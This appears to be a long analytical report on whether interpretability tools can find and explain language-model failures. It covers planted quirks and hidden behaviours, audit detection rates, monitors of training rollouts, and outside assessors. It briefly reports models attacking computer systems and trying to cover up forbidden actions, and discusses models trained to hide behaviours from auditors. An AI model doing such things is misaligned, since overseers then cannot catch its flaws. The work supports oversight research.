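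Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. The models' predictions got worse on the planted training data, and in two of three models they got better on ordinary text.

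Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten planted documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent did well. A natural failure that arises from broad training may therefore lack the traces that made these flaws easy to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks (false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts) in two small open models, for a total of 61 models, including repeats and variations. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often.

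The most realistic method altered some of the data from a model's original preference training, in which it learns to favour one answer over another. The researchers also made 96 "students" by training clean models on the outputs of models with a quirk. They then gave an activation oracle the differences between each model and the model it came from, and measured how often an investigator could identify the quirk from the oracle's answers.

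| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

The average across all students was 16.3%. A researcher could therefore make the same tool look strong or weak without changing the behaviour it was meant to find. The ranking of training methods also changed across quirks and between the two base models, so no simple correction would convert a score on planted flaws into a score on natural ones.

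The best results generally required an earlier version of the model for comparison, which outside investigators often lack. These experiments used models with about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to much larger ones. But the results are a strong reason not to trust a success rate based on only one way of planting flaws.

Researchers also disagree about how to make planted flaws more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount, the oracle did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two, and about the same in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which used medical models, advises against mixing in chat data. It recommends preference training and then merging the model's weights partway back towards the original.

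Some planted flaws may also be too weak to serve as a test. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, a tool's failure to find it is little evidence of how well the tool works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. It required each model to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. It reported results for seven.

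Planted flaws can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide what they had learned, but a bug caused by malformed training data, such as Claude's switch into Russian, involves no such training. Karvonen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether success with planted flaws carries over to natural behaviour. They chose three tools that had helped in audits of planted flaws and found that none helped predict how models behave naturally.

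## What the case studies support about unknown failures in deployed models

Someone who has read several convincing explanations of model bugs might draw any of three increasingly bold conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that such explanations are possible, that researchers who try to explain a bug usually succeed, or that a model is safe if researchers have examined it and found nothing wrong.

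| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An explanation is possible | One correct explanation |
| An attempt usually succeeds | A success rate on a fair sample of failures, with abandoned attempts included |
| A clean audit means a safe model | The share of serious flaws an audit would detect, and how likely such a flaw was beforehand |

### What one good explanation proves

The best defence of hand-picked case studies is that one correct example is enough to show that something is possible, however it was chosen. Yona and colleagues' account of why models fail to repeat a word is a strong example, because it led them to new inputs that cause the same failure. Their account counts against the view that language models' mistakes are inexplicable in principle.

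The defence works only if the example matches the claim. Other people had already reported the repetition problem, so explaining it doesn't prove that anyone can discover a failure by looking inside a model. The glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 do prove that, but only for a kind of failure with an unusually simple signature. The defence also fails when a researcher uses one success to argue that the same tool would explain the next bug.

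### Why eight successes don't show that success is usual

If the eight published bugs were a random sample of all model bugs, and all eight explanations were correct, a reader could reasonably conclude that researchers can explain most bugs. If researchers could explain a share r of all bugs, the chance of explaining all eight would be r⁸, which is below 5% whenever r is below about 69%.

But nobody drew these bugs at random, and without an attempt count, they are compatible with almost any success rate above zero.

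The rates researchers have reported are much lower than 69%. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Tan and colleagues' method explained roughly 15% of the failures on three benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single method, so neither is a general success rate, and a team with several tools and access to the training data might do better. Still, these are the best figures available, and they don't support the claim that attempts usually succeed.

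### What a clean audit is worth

An audit is an organised search for flaws in a model, and it is clean if it finds none. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious flaw, and let d be the probability that the audit would detect such a flaw. If the audit never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(flaw | clean audit) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose that π, the chance that a model has a serious flaw before an audit, is 10%. If an audit that can detect 86% of such flaws finds none, the chance falls to 1.5%. If the audit can detect only 14% of them, the chance falls only to 8.7%, which is close to the original 10%.

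Both detection rates are invented. They are the published and true success rates from the earlier example. A developer who mistook the published rate for the true one would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of nearly six.

Another problem with using those numbers is that they measure how often researchers can explain known failures, rather than how often auditors can detect unknown ones. The detection rate could be lower, because a researcher who explains a failure starts with a prompt that causes it, knows what the model should have done, and can search a tool's output for relevant words. An auditor looking for unknown failures has none of these advantages. But the detection rate could also be higher, because an auditor can sometimes detect a failure without being able to explain it, for example by noticing that a token's embedding is suspiciously small.

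If an audit has a detection rate of d for serious flaws, a clean result multiplies the odds of such a flaw by 1 − d, so strong reassurance requires a very high detection rate. To lower the estimated probability of a serious flaw from 10% to 0.1%, an audit would have to detect about 99.1% of them. Even Land and Bartolo's search for glitch tokens, a single well-understood type of failure, found only 92% of the confirmed cases in OLMo.

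The relevant detection rate is the one for flaws still in the model. Developers test a model before auditing it and fix many easily noticed failures. Suppose the remaining risk is 10% and comes entirely from hard flaws, of which the audit detects 5%. An audit that finds nothing then lowers the risk only to 9.5%.

False alarms weaken a clean result further. If an audit raised an alarm for 14% of flawed models and 14% of sound ones, a clean result would leave the 10% risk unchanged. The forum post *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* describes both kinds of error in NLAs: invented information, and a planted flaw that an NLA missed at a poorly chosen layer.

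Tools that study a replacement model can also miss problems in the original. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers might find no "deception circuit" in the replacement even though the original model contains one, so finding none is far from a guarantee of safety.

### Brain scans and layers of defence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he hoped researchers would eventually be able to give a leading model a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment is working.

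The argument for examining a model's internals is strongest for deception, because a deceptive model's answers are unreliable evidence. Amodei compared questioning such a model to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability providing such a scan within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His optimism came partly from recent work on circuits and partly from an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found the flaw, some with help from interpretability tools.

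He also acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, while researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had traced only a few circuits by hand, out of the millions he expected to exist. The forecast depends on how quickly tools will find and trace the rest, and we can't infer that from a collection of successful cases.

Meeting the 2027 goal would be an achievement, but a clean audit would still not be very reassuring by itself. If an audit detected just over half of serious flaws, a clean result would reduce a 10% risk of a serious flaw to about 5%.

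In 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Proving that something is absent is especially hard. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be confident that it has no mechanism for deception. Nanda therefore thought that interpretability was more promising for showing that a model is misaligned, and that researchers would learn little from failing to show this.

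The calculation above supports this asymmetry when the detection rate is low and false alarms are rare. Nanda was just as sceptical of tests that look only at behaviour, and did not expect either approach to give near certainty about a system much smarter than people without a major breakthrough. But Nanda was not very confident in this forecast, partly because AI systems might do much of the future research.

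In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda instead called for combining imperfect methods in a "portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence. Nanda also praised simple probes as a boring technique that works. Interpretability can be useful in such a portfolio even if it misses most flaws, as long as it catches some that the other methods miss.

Suppose behavioural tests detect 60% of serious flaws, so a clean result reduces a 10% risk of such a flaw to 4.3%. The developer then adds an interpretability tool that detects 14% of serious flaws, and it also finds nothing. If the tool catches only flaws that the tests would also have caught, the risk stays at 4.3%, but if it catches only flaws that the tests miss, the risk falls to 2.8%. The developer needs to know which flaws the tool detects as well as how many. The eight published explanations give little help in judging whether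 the tool catches flaws that tests miss, because all eight bugs were visible in what the models wrote.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has changed its research in line with this more modest view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues announced that the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now works on problems that matter directly for safety and measures its progress empirically.

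Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey, published in November 2026, where they call mechanistic interpretability one part of a layered defence and "not a panacea". They describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer, which many earlier studies made, as largely untested. They also ask whether people could do the same safety work equally well without interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues found that people could predict natural behaviours equally well without it.

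### The dispute over "clean" neural networks

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged one of the main reasons for thinking that models are hard to understand. Many researchers believe that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, a hypothesis known as superposition, so they train SAEs to separate the concepts again. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons make sense as they are.

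Some of that evidence came from Cammarata's own work. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they presented it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks it was ordinary composition, and writes that it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw. If this reinterpretation is right, a single striking example helped make a whole field too pessimistic, so selected cases can mislead researchers toward pessimism as well as optimism.

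InceptionV1 may also have been a misleading model to start with. Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this largely to problems with the network's architecture, and says later improvements made 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret without changing the model's size or training data.

Cammarata reports similar progress with language models. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on choices such as how much weight to give weak activations.

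The essay drew both praise and criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports several objections. To Chris Potts of Stanford University, the essay was little more than a hunch, and the hard problems were as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objected that it gave the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

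Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This uncertainty matters for explaining bugs because a failure may depend on many neurons. If it depends on 20, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, they have only about a 12% chance of understanding all 20. They would still have to work out how the neurons interact.

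Cammarata's 90% concerns whether individual neurons have recognisable functions, while Hilton's 0.01% concerns how much researchers understand about how the model works as a whole, so the two figures may conflict less than they seem to. Neither estimates how often someone could find a failure that nobody had noticed.

Goodfire has since also reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's loss by only 2.9%, according to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so most of the weak activity apparently matters little for ordinary prediction.

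Activity that barely affects average loss could still matter for rare failures. If removing it doubled the loss on one token in 10,000 and had no effect elsewhere, the average would rise by roughly 0.01%. As testingthewaters recalls, one of the field's original aims was to identify and anticipate problematic behaviour that nobody knew about, including in unfamiliar situations. Neurons that make sense on ordinary text are encouraging, but unknown failures may depend on unusual text.

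Hilton's organisation has a different plan for rare failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a method that would detect structure as a model acquires it in training, use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs, and then train the model to reduce the estimate. The method would not need any examples of the failure, whereas testers using ordinary sampling would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

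Winer presents this as his own hope, and several of the necessary components don't exist yet. But such an estimate would address unknown failures much more directly than a larger collection of explained bugs. It would also require an accurate description of the inputs the model will receive after release, which is hard to produce for a product that anyone can use for almost anything.

### When it makes sense to start with tractable cases

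A new field has good reasons to start with cases it can handle. If researchers had first tried attribution graphs on the strangest behaviour of a large agent and failed, they would probably have learned little, because they could not have told whether the method was flawed or the case was too hard. Simple prompts let them check that the graphs predicted the effects of interventions.

This defence succeeds if lessons from easy cases apply to hard ones and researchers go on to try the hard ones. By Cammarata's account, researchers generalised from InceptionV1 too soon. There was nothing wrong with studying a convenient network first, but they should have checked whether its messy last layer was typical before drawing conclusions about neural networks in general.

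The defence also becomes weaker as developers rely more on the tools. A researcher exploring a new method can reasonably ignore bugs that don't suit it, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't, because users will encounter those bugs too. Amodei expected scans to become an important part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models. A scan used that way would need a known detection rate for hard flaws.

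Better tools can gradually reduce the problem. NLAs let researchers study failures that develop over long conversations, which attribution graphs handle badly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLA findings with other methods. Appealing to better tools is convincing when researchers have shown that a new tool works on failures the old one could not handle, but much less so when they only expect future tools to work, because the models are changing too.

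*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers could learn to explain more kinds of failure every year and still fall behind if new models fail in new ways. This trend also makes tools that examine a model's internals more necessary, since a transcript contains less evidence when a model does more of its reasoning silently.

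Partly for that reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks, now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. According to Lindsey, this includes investigating why Claude attacked real computer systems and why models have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Investigators take on incidents like these because the incidents are serious, whether or not they suit the available tools. Such incidents could therefore be a fairer test of interpretability than bugs researchers chose themselves, provided that Anthropic also reports the investigations that end without an explanation. But each investigation still begins after someone has noticed the failure.

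## How to choose and report cases so that success rates can be measured

Bugs drop out of the record at several stages, and no single remedy covers them all, so researchers would have to combine remedies to publish a trustworthy success rate for explaining model bugs.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing failures at random from a list | Researchers attempt the most promising bugs | Bugs missing from the list |
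| Registering attempts in advance | Abandoned attempts go unreported | The choice of bugs to attempt |
| Publishing random cases beside the best | Readers see only the most impressive results | The choice of bugs to attempt |
| Transcript-only baseline | Tools get credit for what any reader could work out | Every stage of selection |
| Predicting unseen failures | Research starts from bugs that people have noticed | Bugs that nobody predicts |
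| Capture–recapture | Nobody knows how many bugs remain unnoticed | Bugs that no search could find |

### Drawing failures from a list

A team can compile a list of failures, draw a random sample and try to explain every failure in it, much as Tan and colleagues did with benchmark mistakes. If a tool would explain 14% of the 1,000 failures on a list, a random sample of 200 would usually give a rate within about four percentage points of 14%, and a sample of 40 would usually give one within about 11 points.

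The team also has to count the bugs it draws but can't reproduce. Suppose it draws 100, fails to reproduce 30 and explains 14. It has explained 14% of the sample but 20% of the bugs it could experiment on. The first figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how likely the next complaint is to be explained, and the second to someone trying to improve the tool.

Choosing cases at random from a skewed list doesn't correct the skew. A list built from user complaints will leave out mistakes that users didn't notice or didn't report. The developer could instead take a random sample of conversations and have people check every reply. This would catch many more mistakes, but it would still miss those the checkers can't recognise, such as a plausible but invented statistic.

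Sampling from a list of bad replies also favors common bugs. If one bug spoils 1,000 replies and another spoils ten, a randomly drawn bad reply is 100 times as likely to come from the first. The team might then explain most of the bad replies it drew while understanding only a few very common bugs.

### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

Researchers might object that a lottery would waste their time on hopeless cases. They can still favour promising bugs if they give every bug on the list a known chance of selection and record it. The estimated share of bugs that the tool can explain is then

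(1/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ/cᵢ

where N is the number of bugs on the list, the sum runs over the bugs that researchers attempted, yᵢ is 1 if they explained bug i and 0 if they didn't, and cᵢ is the chance that they would attempt it.

In the invented example, an easy bug had an 80% chance of being attempted and a hard one 5%. Each easy success therefore counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 bugs and each hard success as 1/0.05 = 20. The 80 easy successes represent 100 bugs and the 2 hard ones represent 40, which makes 140 out of 1,000, or 14%.

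This estimate is less precise than one from 200 bugs drawn with equal chances. Its standard error, or how far it would typically be from the truth, is about 2.7 points, compared with about 2.2 for the equal-chance draw.

Like reweighting by type, this method fails for bugs that have no chance of selection, but the failure is harder to spot. Their weight would be 1/0, but they never enter the sample, so nothing in the calculation looks wrong. If the researchers had attempted only easy bugs, the formula would give 100 explained bugs out of 1,000, or 10%, as if no hard bug could be explained. If they didn't know the length of the list and estimated it from the same weights, they would get 100 out of 200, or 50%. A team can avoid this problem by giving every bug on the list at least a small chance of selection.

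Researchers also have to select bugs at random, using those chances. If they instead pick the hard bugs that look most tractable, 5% is only a hard bug's average chance of being selected, and weighting by it will still overestimate the success rate.

### Registering attempts and showing ordinary ones

Random selection is of little use to readers if researchers don't report their failed attempts. In the invented example, the researchers make 200 attempts and publish 74 of the successes and 12 of the failures. If they had registered all 200 attempts in advance, readers would know that 114 results were missing and that the success rate was between 37% and 94%. If the register also required a one-line outcome for each attempt, readers would know that the success rate for these attempts was 41%. This is still far from 14%, because registration doesn't change which bugs researchers attempt.

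Researchers could also undermine a register without meaning to. Attribution graphs are so quick to screen that someone might look at 20 and register an attempt only for the clearest. The software that generates the graphs could prevent this by logging every prompt. Researchers would then need to mark which prompts they used to try to explain a failure and which they used only to explore.

A register should also record what will count as an explanation, so that researchers can't lower the standard later. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a set of conventions in biology that specifies the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment (which measures the activity of many genes at once). A similar minimum for model bugs could include the source of the failure, the number of attempts and the tools used. Lan and colleagues also caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense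 of rigour.

Publishing randomly chosen cases beside the best ones, as Karvonen and colleagues did, helps readers judge whether the best ones are typical. Random cases also let readers put an upper limit on the share of wrong explanations, which hand-picked cases don't. If a reader checks 20 randomly chosen explanations and finds nothing wrong, that share is probably below 14% in the whole collection, at the usual 95% confidence level.

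If researchers draw ten random cases from their successes, readers can see how good the explanations are, but not how often researchers reach one. Readers can estimate that rate if the cases are drawn from all attempts. In the invented example, ten random attempts would include about four successes and six failures.

### Measuring what a tool adds

A transcript-only baseline shows what a tool adds, but it doesn't make the sample more representative. For a fair comparison, researchers could randomly assign each failure to an investigator with or without the tool, give everyone the same amount of time, and have someone judge the explanations without knowing who wrote them.

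Selection can distort this comparison too. Suppose investigators without the tool can explain 40% of the easy bugs in the invented example and 4% of the hard ones, compared with 50% and 5% with the tool. The tool would raise the success rate by about 8 points, from 33% to 41%, on the 200 bugs that the researchers chose to attempt, but by only about 3 points, from 11% to 14%, on all 1,000 bugs. Even with a baseline, the tool will look more useful than it is unless the sample of bugs is fair.

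### Predicting failures that nobody has seen

All these remedies start from failures somebody has already noticed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using interpretability to predict failures before they appear, then building tests from the predictions.

Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor", which makes the doctor a man. Even if nobody had ever thought of gender bias in translation, researchers might notice that the model's internal representations of professions and gender are entangled. They could then predict that the model will make mistakes when someone's gender doesn't match the one it associates with their profession, and test this with sentences about female doctors.

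The same example shows why it is better to test an explanation's predictions than to check only that it fits the existing data. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors looks the same as one that responds to men. Researchers can tell them apart only with sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. Lee and colleagues also point out that "entangled" is too vague to test. Researchers could measure the angle between two sets of features, the number of dimensions they occupy or the distance between their distributions, and each measure could lead to a different prediction.

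The proposal is an argument and includes no experiment. Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by whether the methods' claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none clearly meets all three standards. They rate SAEs as not reproducible and only possibly predictive. In one study they cite, a feature for refusing requests identified from chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

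Even a successful prediction needs a comparison. Suppose researchers use a tool to write 20 prompts that they expect to cause failures, and the model fails on six. If the model fails on 10% of ordinary prompts, the chance of six or more failures by luck is about 1%. But someone without the tool might also write awkward prompts, and the model might fail on 30% of those. The chance of six or more failures would then be 58%, so the result would be almost no evidence that the tool helped.

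If researchers register their predictions and publish all the results, they can't select only the correct predictions afterwards. Yona and colleagues' work on repeated words comes closest to this kind of test among the published explanations. But accurate predictions don't show what share of a model's failures researchers can predict, because a team might predict 30 failures correctly and miss 3,000 others.

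### A competition with cases set by rule

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that turns prediction into a standard test. AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, an existing contest for models that solve olympiad problems. Each case in the new competition combines a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. Entrants submit a system that must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

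The organisers generate those versions by rewriting problems as templates. For example, one problem gives the lengths of a triangle's three sides and asks for the length of a related line segment. In the template, the three lengths can vary, and a short program calculates the right answer for any suitable set. The organisers can therefore produce as many versions as they need and check the model's answers automatically.

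The competition largely determines in advance which failures entrants attempt. The organisers label each case by a rule and keep 30 test problems private. With at least eight models, those problems yield about 240 test cases. Entrants can't drop the difficult ones, because the score is the share of all test cases that their system classifies correctly. This also means that attempts are counted automatically.

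The organisers' choices still introduce some selection. They exclude unclear cases, such as those where a model only sometimes solves the original problem. A system that does well on the remaining cases could do much worse on the excluded ones, and the planned breakdown of results doesn't include the share of cases excluded. The organisers also take their models from the best AIMO entries, so the results may not carry over to weaker models or to other kinds of task.

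Luck can also raise a team's best score. The public leaderboard shows scores on the private test problems during the competition. If a team submitted 20 systems that guessed at random, we would expect the best to score about 56% on 240 independent cases. The best score could be higher in practice because the actual cases share 30 problems and so may not be independent. The organisers reduce this effect by limiting the number of submissions.

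A high score also wouldn't prove that an entrant had explained the cases. Entrants only have to sort cases into robust and brittle, and they may use token probabilities and other signals that don't require looking inside the model. In early tests on one model, a probe of its activations was right up to 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The three planned baselines don't include a reader who sees only the transcript, and adding one would make it easier to tell whether access to the internals helped.

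### Estimating how many failures remain

Two independent searches for failures in the same model can be used to estimate how many failures it has, including those that neither search found. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first search finds n₁ failures, the second finds n₂, and m failures appear in both. The second search has then found a share m/n₁ of the failures from the first. If it is equally good at finding all the others, it has found the same share of the total, N. So n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

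N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the searches find 40 and 30 failures with 12 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, which leaves an estimated 42 unseen. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap, and its 95% confidence interval is about 65 to 130.

Now suppose the searches share 24 failures instead. The estimated total falls to 50, of which they have found 46, so only four appear to be missing. This estimate assumes that both searches could have found any failure. Suppose the model has 50 easy failures and 500 hard ones that neither search can find. If the first search finds 40 of the easy ones and the second finds 30, the expected overlap is 24 and the estimate is again 50, which is correct for the easy failures but omits all 500 hard ones.

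A large overlap can therefore mean that two searches were thorough or that both found the same easy failures. Researchers can reduce the risk of the latter by using very different methods, such as having one team read conversations while another examines the model's features. If the teams search separate areas, however, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With only six failures in common, the estimate would be 200. A third search can help researchers detect such patterns, but some failures may be missed however many searches they run.

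The teams also need to agree on what counts as the same failure. If one team finds an invented legal citation and the other an invented medical citation, they could count these as one failure or two. The stricter they are about matching, the smaller the overlap and the larger the estimate.

### What outside assessors could sample

Most of these remedies require a list of failures and access to the model, and the developers of commercial models control both. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. With this access,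 METR could plausibly draw a random sample of failures, but the announcement concerns risk assessments and doesn't promise a study of ordinary bugs.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research as outside assessors. METR's part comes closest to what random sampling needs. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample rollouts, the records of what the model did in each training task.

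Suppose the run produced a million rollouts and OpenAI's monitors flagged 10,000 of them. METR could read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged rollouts, chosen at random. If 250 of the flged ones contained real failures, they would represent 250 × 20 = 5,000 failures. If one of the unflagged ones contained a failure, it would represent another 1,980. The estimate would then be that the monitors caught about 72% of the failures. Interpreting a clean audit requires a detection rate like this, but this estimate depends heavily on one rollout. If METR had found two unflagged failures, it would have been 56%.

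METR could also use capture–recapture, treating the monitors as one search and its own investigation as another. But METR will have the monitoring records and a reason to concentrate on what the monitors missed, which would make the overlap between the two searches artificially small and the estimated total too high. METR could avoid this by doing part of its search before opening the records.

These samples would come from a training run, and OpenAI's first assessments cover training and internal use. They would not show how often failures occur in customers' conversations or how many of those failures anyone could explain. An assessor would need a random sample of real conversations to measure that, and would have to protect users' privacy.

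Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce's staff will review selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts, but OpenAI decides whether they get any further access. If OpenAI chooses the transcripts, a random sample of them will keep any bias in that choice. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will know about some of the gaps. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

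Goodfire's project is the most relevant to explaining bugs, because it will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses, but unless it also reports how many failures it investigated, outsiders could end up with another collection of successful cases.

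Counting attempts also requires knowing which investigations a company's own staff abandoned. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. An outsider would be most likely to learn about abandoned work from those messages and conversations. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

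In the project described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The paper treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the project.

METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An assessor who sampled failures could publish a similar table of every case drawn, recording whether anyone reproduced and explained it, even where the developer withheld the details. Readers could calculate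 a success rate from such a table, and it would reveal little about how the model works.
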